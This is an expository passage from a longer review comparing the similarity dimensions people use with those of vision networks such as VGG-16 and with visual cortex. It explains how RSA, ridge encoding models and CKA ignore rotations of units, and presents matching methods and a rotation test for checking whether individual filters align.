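The similarity tables for people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. To see where this agreement came from, the researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. A few pairs reached about 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually from there. Even a correlation of 0.80 means the two dimensions share only 64% of their variance. It took 40 network dimensions to capture 95% of the shared variance, so the overall agreement did not come from a handful of good pairs.

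Next, they looked for photographs with a high value on one dimension of a pair and a low value on the other. In a pair related to animals, the human dimension consistently had high values for animals, including some with very low values on the network's dimension. The network's dimension also had high values for cages, mesh and natural objects. In a pair related to string, the photographs with high values on the human dimension all showed something like string. The network's dimension also had high values for other things, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

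The study illustrates this with only three pairs, so it does not establish how common such mismatches are. But all three were among the more strongly correlated pairs, and there is little reason to expect weaker pairs to match better. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so responding to cages as if they were animals would barely lower the correlation on a typical set of photographs.

### The same choice for different reasons

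Two systems can also give the same answers using different dimensions. Suppose a person has a dimension for animals, and a network has one for woolly texture. A sheep and an alpaca both have a value of 1.5 on each dimension, and a hammer has 0. Under the formula for odd-one-out choices, both systems have an 83% chance of choosing the hammer. If a woollen jumper replaces the hammer, the person has an 83% chance of choosing the jumper, because it has a value of 0 on the animal dimension. But the jumper has a value of 1.5 on the network's texture dimension, so all three pairs are equally similar and each item has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

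Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for such cases in 10 million trios. They removed one dimension at a time, measured how much the probability of the predicted choice changed, and treated the dimension that caused the largest change as the most relevant. For people, this dimension was usually semantic, and semantic dimensions dominated even more than in the ratings. For VGG-16, it was more often visual or mixed. In a sizable share of trios, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

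This weakens the behavioural evidence for the first two views. A network may predict most human choices because it uses human psychological dimensions, or because it uses a different property, such as woolly texture, and the image collection has too few jumpers to reveal the difference.

### Category names predict judgements better than network layers

If networks only approximate the properties people use, a list of those properties should predict people's judgements better than the networks do. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), using 92 photographs of people, animals, natural objects and manufactured objects. Sixteen people arranged the photographs on a screen, putting similar ones close together. Fifteen people listed the objects' visual features, such as "eye" or "red", and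 their categories, such as "face" or "animal". Another 14 decided which labels applied to which photographs. Merging labels that nearly always went together left 120 features and 114 categories.

The researchers gave a separate non-negative weight to every label, every filter in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and every unit in their fully connected layers. They fitted the weights to 84 photographs and tested them on the other eight, repeating this until they had predictions for every pair.

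In both networks, the final layer predicted the judgements best. Weighting individual filters improved the predictions from the later convolutional layers, but these were still worse than the final layer's. The categories predicted the judgements better than any layer of either network, unless the researchers used only very specific categories, such as "great dane". Adding a network layer to the full set of categories did not improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse, possibly because there were too many weights to fit. The convolutional layers also contained information about contours, but this information did little to explain how people arranged the photographs.

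The task favoured categories, and all but one of the 16 people said afterwards that they had arranged the photographs by category, using shape and colour mainly within each group. The category model also has a large advantage over a network, because people had already recognised the objects. And a model with 114 overlapping labels, each with its own weight, is fairly similar to a set of yes-or-no psychological dimensions. The study therefore does not show that people think in categories instead of dimensions, but it does show that these two networks lacked some of the information people use to judge similarity, or at least did not make it easily available. VGG-16 was considerably more accurate than AlexNet at naming objects, the task both were trained on, but no better at predicting the similarity judgements.

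### Differences between networks and visual cortex

A network might be a poor model of people's judgements and still be a good model of their visual cortex. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 networks with functional MRI data from three experiments, each with six or ten people. The participants viewed blocks of pictures from up to eight categories: bodies, cars, cats, chairs, elephants, faces, houses and scissors. For each brain region and each network layer, they made a table of distances between the categories, then correlated the regions' tables with the layers' tables. They divided each correlation by the noise ceiling and squared the result to get the share of explainable variance that the layer accounted for. For example, a correlation of 0.62 with a ceiling of 0.80 gives (0.62/0.80)²,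 or 60%.

For everyday objects, several networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, reached the ceiling in early visual areas. None reached it in the two higher areas that process objects, where the best result was about 60%. The higher areas and the later network layers both separated animate from inanimate things, but they arranged the categories differently within those groups. Faces and bodies were next to each other in the networks' arrangement but far apart in the brain's. Excluding voxels that responded selectively to faces, bodies or scenes made little difference.

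One experiment also included nine categories of artificial objects, for which neither people nor networks had an existing category. The networks that had reached the ceiling in early visual areas for everyday objects did not reach it for these objects, and 13 of the 14 networks also fell short in the higher areas. The higher brain areas seemed to group the shapes by both their overall form and their local details, while the later network layers relied mainly on local details. The third view predicts this pattern of good agreement on familiar kinds of image and less agreement on unfamiliar ones.

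Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that training a network to rely more on shape did not make its responses more like the brain's. They tested versions of ResNet-50 trained on photographs whose texture had been replaced with the style of a random painting. Earlier work had found that this training makes a network rely more on shape when naming objects. In several cases, the version trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain better.

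These comparisons have limits. Eight categories give only 28 distances and six give only 15, and each category's response was an average over several pictures. The researchers also compared the networks' responses without fitting them to brain data. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, found that different designs all did equally well after such fitting. The fitted models could also explain responses in primary visual cortex by giving more weight to early layers. The networks may therefore fall short partly because they give the right properties the wrong weights, rather than because they lack those properties. But a fitted model that works on photographs of everyday objects could still fail on artificial ones.

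### Are networks and brains converging?

These differences may disappear as networks improve. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024, networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. Huh and others also speculated that the brain's visual representations are another example of this convergence. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), Mineault expects convergence by default but collects evidence of where it fails. The essay expands on Mineault's side of a November 2026 debate with the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton about whether models that predict brain activity can also explain how the brain works (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026).

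Networks account for only about half the variance in the responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, and this figure has barely changed in ten years. Mineault calls this the predictive gap and considers it the most obvious failure. Mineault cites Linsley, Feng and Serre, who found in 2025 that networks with more than about 70% accuracy at naming objects are worse at predicting these neurons and at matching human judgements. Also in 2025, Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on more data kept improving the match with behaviour, while the match with neurons levelled off.

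This is good evidence against simply waiting for better networks, but less clear evidence for the third view. The half that networks fail to predict could depend on properties they lack altogether, and they might predict the other half using the same properties the brain uses.

The geometry gap, as Mineault calls it, is more relevant. Muzellec and Kar reported in 2026 that predicting network units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from network units. Mineault takes this to mean that networks represent more dimensions than the brain does, and suggests that many of the extra ones are brittle features that generalise poorly. In support of this, neurons better predicted the units of networks trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them.

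The brain may also balance detail and robustness differently than networks do. Mineault cites recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques, in which the variance of neural responses along the nth largest dimension is roughly proportional to 1/n. In theory, a slower decline would make responses change abruptly with tiny changes in the image, and a faster one would limit how much information they could carry.

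This may be compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions, though the two seem to conflict. Mineault's explanation is that small dimensions have little effect on such comparisons, so a network could also have many dimensions of its own. If so, a filter picked at random is much more likely to belong to the network's own dimensions than to the ones it shares with brains.

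### Do the results extend beyond one classifier?

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and results from its last hidden layer may not apply to other networks. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the ratings for ResNet-50, DenseNet, a version of ResNet-50 trained without labels, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. All four had the same visual bias. The researchers also extracted dimensions from three of VGG-16's convolutional layers, after averaging each filter's map over the image. These layers matched people less well than the last hidden layer did, and their dimensions were even more visual. That result matters more for the question of convolutional filters than the one for the last hidden layer.

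Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated picture in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They studied 162 networks, 99 of them convolutional. For each network, they calculated the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs in the last hidden layer and broke those similarities down into 50 non-negative dimensions. They scored each dimension by how closely it matched a counterpart in each of the other networks, then had online raters label 1,059 of the dimensions.

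Raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting both human choices and recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. Network design, size and accuracy at naming objects did not explain how widely a network's dimensions were shared.

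These findings suggest that the third view goes too far if it denies that networks have any semantic dimensions resembling people's. But raters labelled each dimension using the 64 photographs with the highest values, and those labels may not fit the other photographs. VGG-16's animal dimension also looked convincing on its best photographs. A separate analysis of all the photographs is more reassuring because, for the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between types of object rather than between photographs of the same type.

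The match with behaviour was still modest. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Dimensions derived from people's own choices predict about 64%. Some of the gap between 42% and 64% arises because the researchers used only half of each network's dimensions and did not fit their weights to people.

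The less widely shared dimensions also contributed as much to a network's similarities as the shared ones. So the dimensions peculiar to a network are not all minor, although Mineault's explanation might suggest that they are. Some are prominent enough to appear among the top 50, and there could be many more below that.

### Training on images and text

A network can learn to name objects without learning much of what people know about them. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's training data and task affected its match with human judgements much more than its size or design did. Networks represented concepts such as food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so a network would have to learn the connection from something other than their appearance.

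CLIP, which is trained to match photographs with descriptions, had a smaller visual bias than the other networks that Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. The bias did not disappear, even though this task is largely semantic. The result therefore supports a weaker version of the third view, in which the difference between networks and people depends on training rather than being inherent to networks.

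Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also found that a linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements substantially improved predictions of two other sets. This supports the second view, at least for the broad structure of people's judgements.

### Judgement and vision may use different properties

Similarity judgements can draw on knowledge that visual cortex lacks. The human dimensions could be mostly semantic because the task invites people to think about meaning, while their visual systems might still rely on visual properties similar to those a network uses. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and regard the extent to which object recognition is visual as an open question.

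This is a serious objection to using their study as evidence about the brain. But the study is still evidence that VGG-16's dimensions differ from the ones people use in judging similarity, and Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found differences between networks and visual cortex itself. CLIP also tends to predict human visual cortex better than networks trained only on images. One might expect the opposite if visual cortex were as visually biased as VGG-16, although CLIP's larger and more varied training data could also explain its advantage.

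### Simulated choices are not filters

The 70 VGG-16 dimensions depend on the method used to derive them. That method uses a dot product that weights every unit equally, so a property with little effect on the dot product could be present in the layer and still not appear among the 70. The dimensions also come from a fully connected layer, which has no convolutional filters.

Even the mismatched pairs do not rule out the second view. VICE might divide the same information differently for people and for the network, so that the human animal dimension corresponds to a combination of several network dimensions, which pairing dimensions one at a time would miss. The network's space could still contain a good animal direction, even though the low overall correlation shows that the two spaces are not just rotated copies of each other.

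Researchers could check this with the photographs of cages and mesh. They would use other photographs to fit a direction in VGG-16 to the human animal dimension, then calculate its values for empty cages and for the animals that the network's own dimension missed. If the values were low for the cages and high for the animals, the network would contain something close to the human dimension. If the direction made the same mistakes as the network's own dimension, its good fit on ordinary photographs would depend on things that usually appear alongside animals.

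## What standard brain comparisons can and cannot show about filters

Researchers can test how well a network predicts the responses of visual cortex, instead of relying on similarity judgements. How they calculate the match determines whether a good score is evidence that the network's filters resemble something in the cortex. Three common methods, RSA, encoding models and centred kernel alignment (CKA), can all give a network a perfect score even if none of its filters matches any single dimension of the brain's responses.

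### Three ways to calculate a match

Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide RSA into four steps. Researchers estimate the response pattern for each image, calculate how far apart the patterns are for each pair of images, compare the brain's distances with the network's, and estimate how uncertain the result is. With N images there are N(N − 1)/2 distances, so 62 images give 1,891. If d_brain and d_net are the two lists of distances, the score is

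RSA = corr(d_brain, d_net)

where corr is an ordinary correlation or a rank correlation. Multiplying all of a network's responses by the same number doesn't change the score.

The effect of rotating the axes depends on the type of distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the score stays the same if the rotation preserves the distances between images, as it does with Euclidean distance. Rotation can change correlation distance, an older choice that equals one minus the correlation between two response patterns. For example, if two images produce responses of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) on three units, rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes their correlation distance from 1.5 to 1. Correlation distance still can't test the filters' axes, because it treats only one direction differently from the rest, the one along which all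 the units' responses rise together.

Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend Euclidean distance or refinements of it that deal with noise. One refinement, Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to voxels that are noisy or that duplicate each other. Another corrects for noise that makes even identical patterns look different. To make this correction, researchers measure the difference between two patterns in two separate sets of scans and multiply the results instead of squaring one of them. If the true difference is zero, the products average about zero because they are as likely to be negative as positive.

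Pooling neurons into voxels can also distort the distances between representations. According to *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, random pooling roughly preserves these distances if the positive and negative weights balance, but not otherwise. A voxel mostly adds up the activity of its neurons, so its weights probably don't balance.

An encoding model predicts a voxel's response to image x as

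ŷ(x) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x) + b

where f_k(x) is the response of unit k. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_x [y(x) − ŷ(x)]² + α Σ_k w_k²

where y(x) is the measured response and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Researchers usually choose α by testing predictions on held-out parts of the training data. The final score is typically the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images, divided by the noise ceiling.

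Without the penalty, any reversible linear change to the network's responses leaves the predictions the same, because the weights can undo it. These changes include rotating the axes, stretching some of them, or tilting them towards each other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that any measure unaffected by all these changes gives the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are images, barring exact redundancies in the responses. With the penalty, stretching matters because a unit with small responses needs a large weight, but rotation still makes no difference.

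Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as an alternative that requires no fitting. Let X be a table of network responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the brain. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The table YᵀX has one entry for every pairing of a voxel with a network unit, and each entry measures how much the two rise and fall together. CKA adds up the squares of these entries, so strong overlap in a few pairs can produce the same total as weaker overlap in many.

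CKA stays the same when the axes are rotated or all the responses are rescaled together, but it changes when some axes are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues consider this a good compromise, partly because the units of a network have no fixed order and a score shouldn't depend on how they are numbered. Ignoring rotation guarantees this, but it also means that CKA can't distinguish a filter from a mixture of filters.

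### A rotation that changes the units but not the scores

Suppose one network has a unit for roundness and a unit for redness. A second network instead has units for the mixtures (roundness + redness)/√2 and (redness − roundness)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both networks process four images.

| Image | Roundness unit | Redness unit | Sum unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
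| White ball | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Red box | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| White box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The white ball and the red box are 1.41 apart in both networks, as are the red ball and the white box. The other four pairs are 1 apart in both. RSA with Euclidean distance therefore gives the two networks a perfect similarity score of 1. But the original network has one unit that correlates perfectly with roundness and another that correlates perfectly with redness. In the rotated network, no unit's correlation with either property exceeds 0.71 in absolute value, so no single unit explains more than half the variance in either.

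Regression can't distinguish the networks either. If a voxel's response is 3 × roundness + redness, the weights for the original network are 3 and 1. For the rotated network they are 2.83 and −1.41, which give the same prediction for every image. The squared weights add up to 10 in both cases, so the ridge penalty is also the same. (Ridge regression can give different results if researchers first rescale each unit to have the same variance, but this depends on how much each unit varies, not on what it means.)

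For CKA, each pairing of an original unit with a mixed one has an entry of 0.71 or −0.71. The squares of these four entries add up to 2, and the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2, so the score is 1. Mixing the units spreads the overlap over four pairs instead of two but doesn't change the total.

The next table compares this rotation with a different change, in which the roundness unit's response is three times as large.

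| Change to the network | RSA | CKA | Regression without a penalty | Best single-unit correlation with roundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Triple the roundness unit | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

In Luo and colleagues' model, attention can triple a unit's response. This changes RSA and CKA scores even though every unit keeps the same meaning, but a rotation that leaves no unit for roundness doesn't change them. A low score may therefore mean only that a network has the right dimensions with the wrong weights, and a high score doesn't show that any unit corresponds to a dimension.

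Regression weights depend on the fitting method, so they do not necessarily show which units matter. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used a fully connected layer of AlexNet to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. They used ridge regression and then a method that allows only positive weights and pushes most of them to zero. The two methods predicted new responses about equally well.

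Prince and colleagues then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights under each method and measured which categories the network became worse at naming. Across 1,000 categories, the losses under the two methods correlated at only 0.149. With the sparse, positive weights, several of the worst-affected categories, such as trombones and balance beams, had faces in their photographs. With the ridge weights, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles. This result comes from one region in one person, but it shows that a good ridge prediction doesn't identify the units responsible.

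### Many networks score about the same

Storrs and colleagues found that fitting networks to brain data removed most of the differences between their scores. If brain comparisons could pick out the right filters, one might expect networks with different filters to score differently. The study used scans of 24 people viewing 62 images and nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers. The researchers reduced each layer to 100 principal components, weighted these to match the distances in inferotemporal cortex, and then combined the layers. They tested the result on images and people left out of the fitting.

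Fitting weights to the components raised the share of explainable variance that the trained networks explained from an average of 21% to 48%. Before fitting, eight of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than individual people do, but afterwards none did. Fitting can correct for differences in proportion. For example, two networks might both have filters for edges at every angle, but most of the filters in one might be for a single angle.

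The features in this study, though, were each layer's principal components rather than its individual filters. Rotating a layer's units doesn't change the directions of these components, so the fitted scores would have been just as high for networks whose filters had no recognisable meaning.

More recent networks and larger datasets have produced much the same results. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The study counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the range of uncertainty around the best score. In most brain regions, several networks were equivalent, including convolutional networks and transformers trained on quite different tasks.

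Höfling and colleagues also measured how well one person's brain scans predicted another's. With ridge regression, the best networks equalled or beat this standard in almost every region, but with RSA they did not. A single person's scans are noisy predictors, so the ridge regression result is less impressive than it sounds. Averaging the other nine people's scans gave a substantially higher standard, which Höfling and colleagues think may be a more meaningful target.

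A further test, meant to separate the tied networks, compared each region with all the others. For example, one person's primary visual cortex predicts nearby early areas in another person better than distant ones, and this pattern was stable across people. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. With regression, some of the top-ranked video networks matched primary visual cortex and higher areas about equally well, which shouldn't happen if the networks resembled one area in particular. The test is useful, but it compares whole regions and layers rather than filters.

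Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, studied more than 600 networks using eight datasets, including recordings from monkeys' neurons, functional MRI, and electrical and magnetic recordings from people. Networks trained on more images or with more computing power matched the brain better at first, but the gains levelled off in every dataset. Measures other than regression showed the same pattern.

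Network design mattered a good deal when training data was scarce. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with brain-inspired feedback connections, did well early on, while transformers lagged. With more training, the gap narrowed and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. A high score on a brain comparison is therefore hardly evidence that the cortex has something like convolutional filters.

The amount of brain data affected the score more than anything about the networks. Each time Gokce and colleagues doubled the number of scanned images used to fit the regression, the score rose by about the same amount. In four datasets, the fitted curves didn't level off before reaching a perfect score. This extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that a network can score poorly simply because researchers have too few scans to estimate the regression weights. Gokce and colleagues caution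 that better predictions don't establish that a network works the way the brain does.

Both of these 2026 studies also used random projections, which replace a layer's units with random weighted sums of them, to keep the calculations manageable. Höfling and colleagues reduced every layer to 5,919 sums, and Gokce and colleagues used 30,000 for their main comparison of networks. This is reasonable because random projections approximately preserve distances, but the data they compared with the brain no longer contained individual filters.

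### High scores from different image properties

Besides rotation, a good score can also mislead when two systems respond to different features that happen to occur together in the objects tested. Suppose one system responds only to how surfaces reflect light, and another only to overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and rounded, and dogs are neither, so both systems would represent balloons and light bulbs as similar to each other and different from dogs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, then test how high a score such coincidences can produce.

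Researchers trained one copy of VGG-16 to sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained another copy on the same photographs with one altered pixel in each, whose position revealed the class. The second copy classified images perfectly with the altered pixel but did little better than guessing without it, so it had learned to rely on the pixel. The researchers had chosen the pixel positions so that classes far apart in the normal network also had pixels far apart. When both copies processed images with the pixel, the RSA score between them was about as high as between two normally trained copies. The score was much lower when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between classes in the normal network.

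The same manipulation worked with real brain data. Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch to each photograph from an earlier study of macaques, positioning the patches so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between the responses to the photographs in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the cortex as well as a network trained normally on photographs, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches.

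One objection is that the experimenters built the coincidence into the images using the same distances they wanted to match. Their last experiment partly answers this. They used images of faces, bodies and objects that were common in earlier comparisons of networks with people, and placed the pixels according to a simple family tree, without using brain data. The pixels for animate things went in one part of the image and those for inanimate things in another, with separate clusters for faces and bodies. The network that relied on the pixel still matched human inferotemporal cortex as well as one trained on natural photographs. The match was worse when they placed the pixels at random.

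Animals tend to resemble each other more than they resemble vehicles in colour, texture and outline, as well as in being alive. Any of these properties could therefore produce roughly the right distances. Dujmović and colleagues show that a high RSA score is compatible with a complete mismatch in what the two systems respond to, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that such coincidences explain any published result.

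This is a problem for encoding models too, because new photographs from the same collection will usually contain the same coincidences. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), the same group urges researchers to alter images in theoretically motivated ways. In the example of reflectance and shape, that would mean including matt balloons and glossy dogs. Researchers can also generate images designed to make equally successful networks produce different predictions.

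### Which brain dimensions a network recovers

An overall score doesn't show which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. For instance, two networks could each predict half of the variance, but a different half. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check which parts a network predicts.

The method uses repeated scans of one person viewing the same images. In a given brain area, each image produces a pattern of responses across voxels, and a dimension of the response is a direction in the space of these patterns. The method repeatedly splits the scans in half at random, predicts one half from the other, and records the directions that the predictions recover. Each direction u_j has a weight ω_j that reflects how consistently it turned up across splits. Unlike principal component analysis, this doesn't favour directions that vary a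 lot only because of noise.

They then predict the same person's responses from a network, or from another person's scans. The predictions vary along a limited set of directions, which form the columns of a table Q. The share of each reproducible direction that the predictions recover is

coverage_j = ‖Qᵀu_j‖²

Suppose the reproducible directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predictions vary only along (0.8, 0.6). The coverage is 0.8² = 0.64 for the first direction and 0.6² = 0.36 for the second. If the directions have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average coverage is about 0.56.

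Nakamura and colleagues applied this method to brain responses in areas from primary visual cortex to V4, using 515 images that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen repeatedly. Three directions carried 89% of the weight on average. Predictions from another person's brain covered 96% of the leading direction and a weighted average of 87% across the top ten.

They then looked for cases in which a trained network and a randomly initialised copy of it predicted the same brain area almost equally well, with correlations no more than 0.01 apart. They found 29 such cases in three convolutional networks and a transformer. For comparison, they used pairs of human brains that also predicted equally well. Average coverage differed by less than 0.035 for 90% of those pairs. The trained and random networks differed by more than that in 23 of the 29 cases, and in 21 of them the trained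 network had the higher coverage.

A random network has learned nothing about objects, so if it gets the same score as a trained one, the score can't be evidence for learned filters. The coverage results show that training made a difference that the usual score didn't detect. But these results come only from early and intermediate areas, and it isn't clear that they would hold in higher areas, where most of the human dimensions in THINGS have their strongest effects.

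Coverage doesn't identify filters either, because rotating a network's units leaves the predicted responses, and therefore the coverage, essentially unchanged. Nakamura and colleagues also don't interpret the brain's directions, because slightly different analyses can return rotated versions of them. The method is better suited to testing whether a network lacks something the brain has. If networks consistently missed a direction that other people's brains recovered, that would support the view that networks rely on different image properties.

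### When the axes may not matter

Measures that ignore rotation make sense when the question is what information a brain area makes available. A neuron in the next area can compute 3 × roundness + redness from the mixed units in the earlier example just as well as from the original ones. Dujmović and colleagues credit Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen with a version of this argument, in which the distances between patterns capture what a later area can read out, however the information is divided among neurons. Ignoring rotation also makes it possible to compare people, since two brains are not expected to match neuron for neuron.

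The argument assumes that the next area can use any weights and that negative responses are passed on. But neurons can't fire at negative rates. In the example, a ReLU would change the difference unit's response to the white ball from −0.71 to 0. The difference unit would then give 0 for both balls, while the sum unit's response to the red ball is twice its response to the white ball. Any weighted sum of the two units that gives 0 for the white box must therefore give twice as much for the red ball as for the white ball, so it can't produce the correct values of 4 and 3. Prince and colleagues make the same general point that in networks that pass on only positive signals, the direction each unit responds to affects what later layers can compute.

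Yamins and Nayebi offer a stronger defence of linear fits. Their theorem implies that a close linear match in successive layers forces the axes to match too, which would make the choice of measure fairly unimportant for hard tasks. They also point out that early layers tend to match early brain areas best and late layers tend to match later areas best, which would be surprising if a good fit came only from having thousands of units to choose from.

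The evidence for this ordering is mixed. In Storrs and colleagues' data, it appeared only after fitting, when the best match with primary visual cortex came 48% of the way through the networks on average and the best match with inferotemporal cortex 70%. Before fitting, the figures were 59% and 56%. Even a perfect ordering would mainly show that networks and brains build up complex features in similar stages. It would not show that they divide those features among units in the same way, unless the theorem's conditions also held.

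The axes of a psychological space matter because they determine which properties a person can attend to separately, even if every later brain area can read out any direction in that space. If the analysis ignores rotation, scans of people looking at photographs with no reason to attend to one property over another are compatible with any choice of axes. To use such scans as evidence about filters, researchers need a score that changes when the axes are rotated.

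## Comparisons that depend on individual filters

A score that changes with the axes has to compare units one at a time. The comparison usually starts with a table that has a row for every unit in one system and a column for every unit in the other. Each entry is the correlation between the two units' responses to the same images. Matching methods differ in how they choose pairs from this table.

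### Pairing filters across networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried two of these methods on four copies of a network similar to AlexNet. The copies started from different random weights, learned from the same photographs, and reached almost the same accuracy. One-to-one matching gives every filter its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the total correlation. Semi-matching pairs each filter in one network with the most similar filter in the other, even if several filters share a partner.

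With semi-matching, some first-layer filters had partners with correlations close to 1, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching mostly agreed about the filters with good partners, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of filters for the same job. If one network has six filters for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with a filter that has little to do with faces.

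Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small groups of directions but not the particular axes within each group. That would favour the view that dimensions are directions spread across many filters. But they didn't compare the filters with rotated mixtures of them, so a middling correlation such as 0.6 is hard to interpret. If two networks have similar geometry, some of their units will correlate by chance, even if the networks don't share axes.

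### Why wide layers score too well

Semi-matching also favours layers with many units, so a wide enough layer would seem similar to almost any other. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a small example of this bias. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X resembles any unit in Y. Network Z has six units, three identical to X's and three identical to Y's. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so both networks get a semi-matching score of 1 with Z, even though their score with each other is 0.

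Their alternative, soft matching, lets units share partners but limits how much each unit can contribute. The score is

s = max over P of Σ_ij P_ij corr(x_i, y_j)

where x_i is the response of unit i in one system, y_j is the response of unit j in the other, and P_ij is the share of the total weight that goes to that pair. No share can be negative. If the systems have N_x and N_y units, the shares for each unit in the first must add up to 1/N_x and those for each unit in the second to 1/N_y. Khosla and Williams compare this to moving goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible, where every sender has to empty its stock and every receiver has to fill up.

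In the example, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its twin in Z can take only 1/6, so the other 1/6 has to go to an unrelated unit. Only the three twins contribute to the score, which is 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. If both systems have the same number of units, soft matching gives the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

Soft matching is sensible for comparing two whole networks but poor for finding psychological dimensions among filters. Suppose people use 50 dimensions, and a layer of 500 filters contains a perfect copy of each one and 450 unrelated filters. Each copy can take a weight of only 1/500, so the score is 50/500 = 0.1, even though a single filter matches each dimension perfectly. Semi-matching from dimensions to filters gives the correct score of 1, but it still needs some adjustment for the number of filters available.

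Testing on new images solves only part of the problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes a version that chooses each unit's partner using one set of images and calculates the correlation on another. This corrects for partners that matched only because of noise, but not for the advantage of a wide layer, which has more chances to contain a unit that really is similar.

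### The rotation test

A better control is to compare the units with rotated versions of themselves. The rotated layer has the same number of units and the same distances between images, so neither can explain a difference in the score. The test has four steps:

1. Using one set of images, find the best partner in the source system for each unit in the target system.
2. Keep those pairs, and calculate their average correlation on a different set of images.
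3. Rotate the axes of the source system slightly, and repeat the first two steps.
4. Keep increasing the rotation until the axes are completely random.

If the two systems share axes, the score should fall as the rotation increases, whereas rotation should make no systematic difference if the original axes are arbitrary. To rotate gradually, researchers choose a random rotation Q and apply a fraction of it, Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. For example, if Q turns a pair of axes by 80 degrees, Q^0.25 turns them by 20 degrees.

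How far the score could fall depends on how correlated the units are before rotation. In a layer of 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, after a full random rotation, each unit would correlate at only about 0.14 with its best match among the new axes. Real units tend to be correlated with one another, so random mixtures of them are also similar to each other, and the score usually stays well above 0.14.

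Khosla and Williams displayed the weights of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer before and after a random rotation. The original filters include clear edge detectors, while the rotated ones show hardly any trace of them.

Khosla and Williams then used soft matching to run a version of the rotation test on deeper layers. They compared ResNet20 convolutional networks that started from different random weights, ResNet20 with VGG-16, and networks trained on different sets of small photographs. In each comparison, the score was highest for the original axes and fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. Khosla and Williams describe the networks' axes as similar but not identical.

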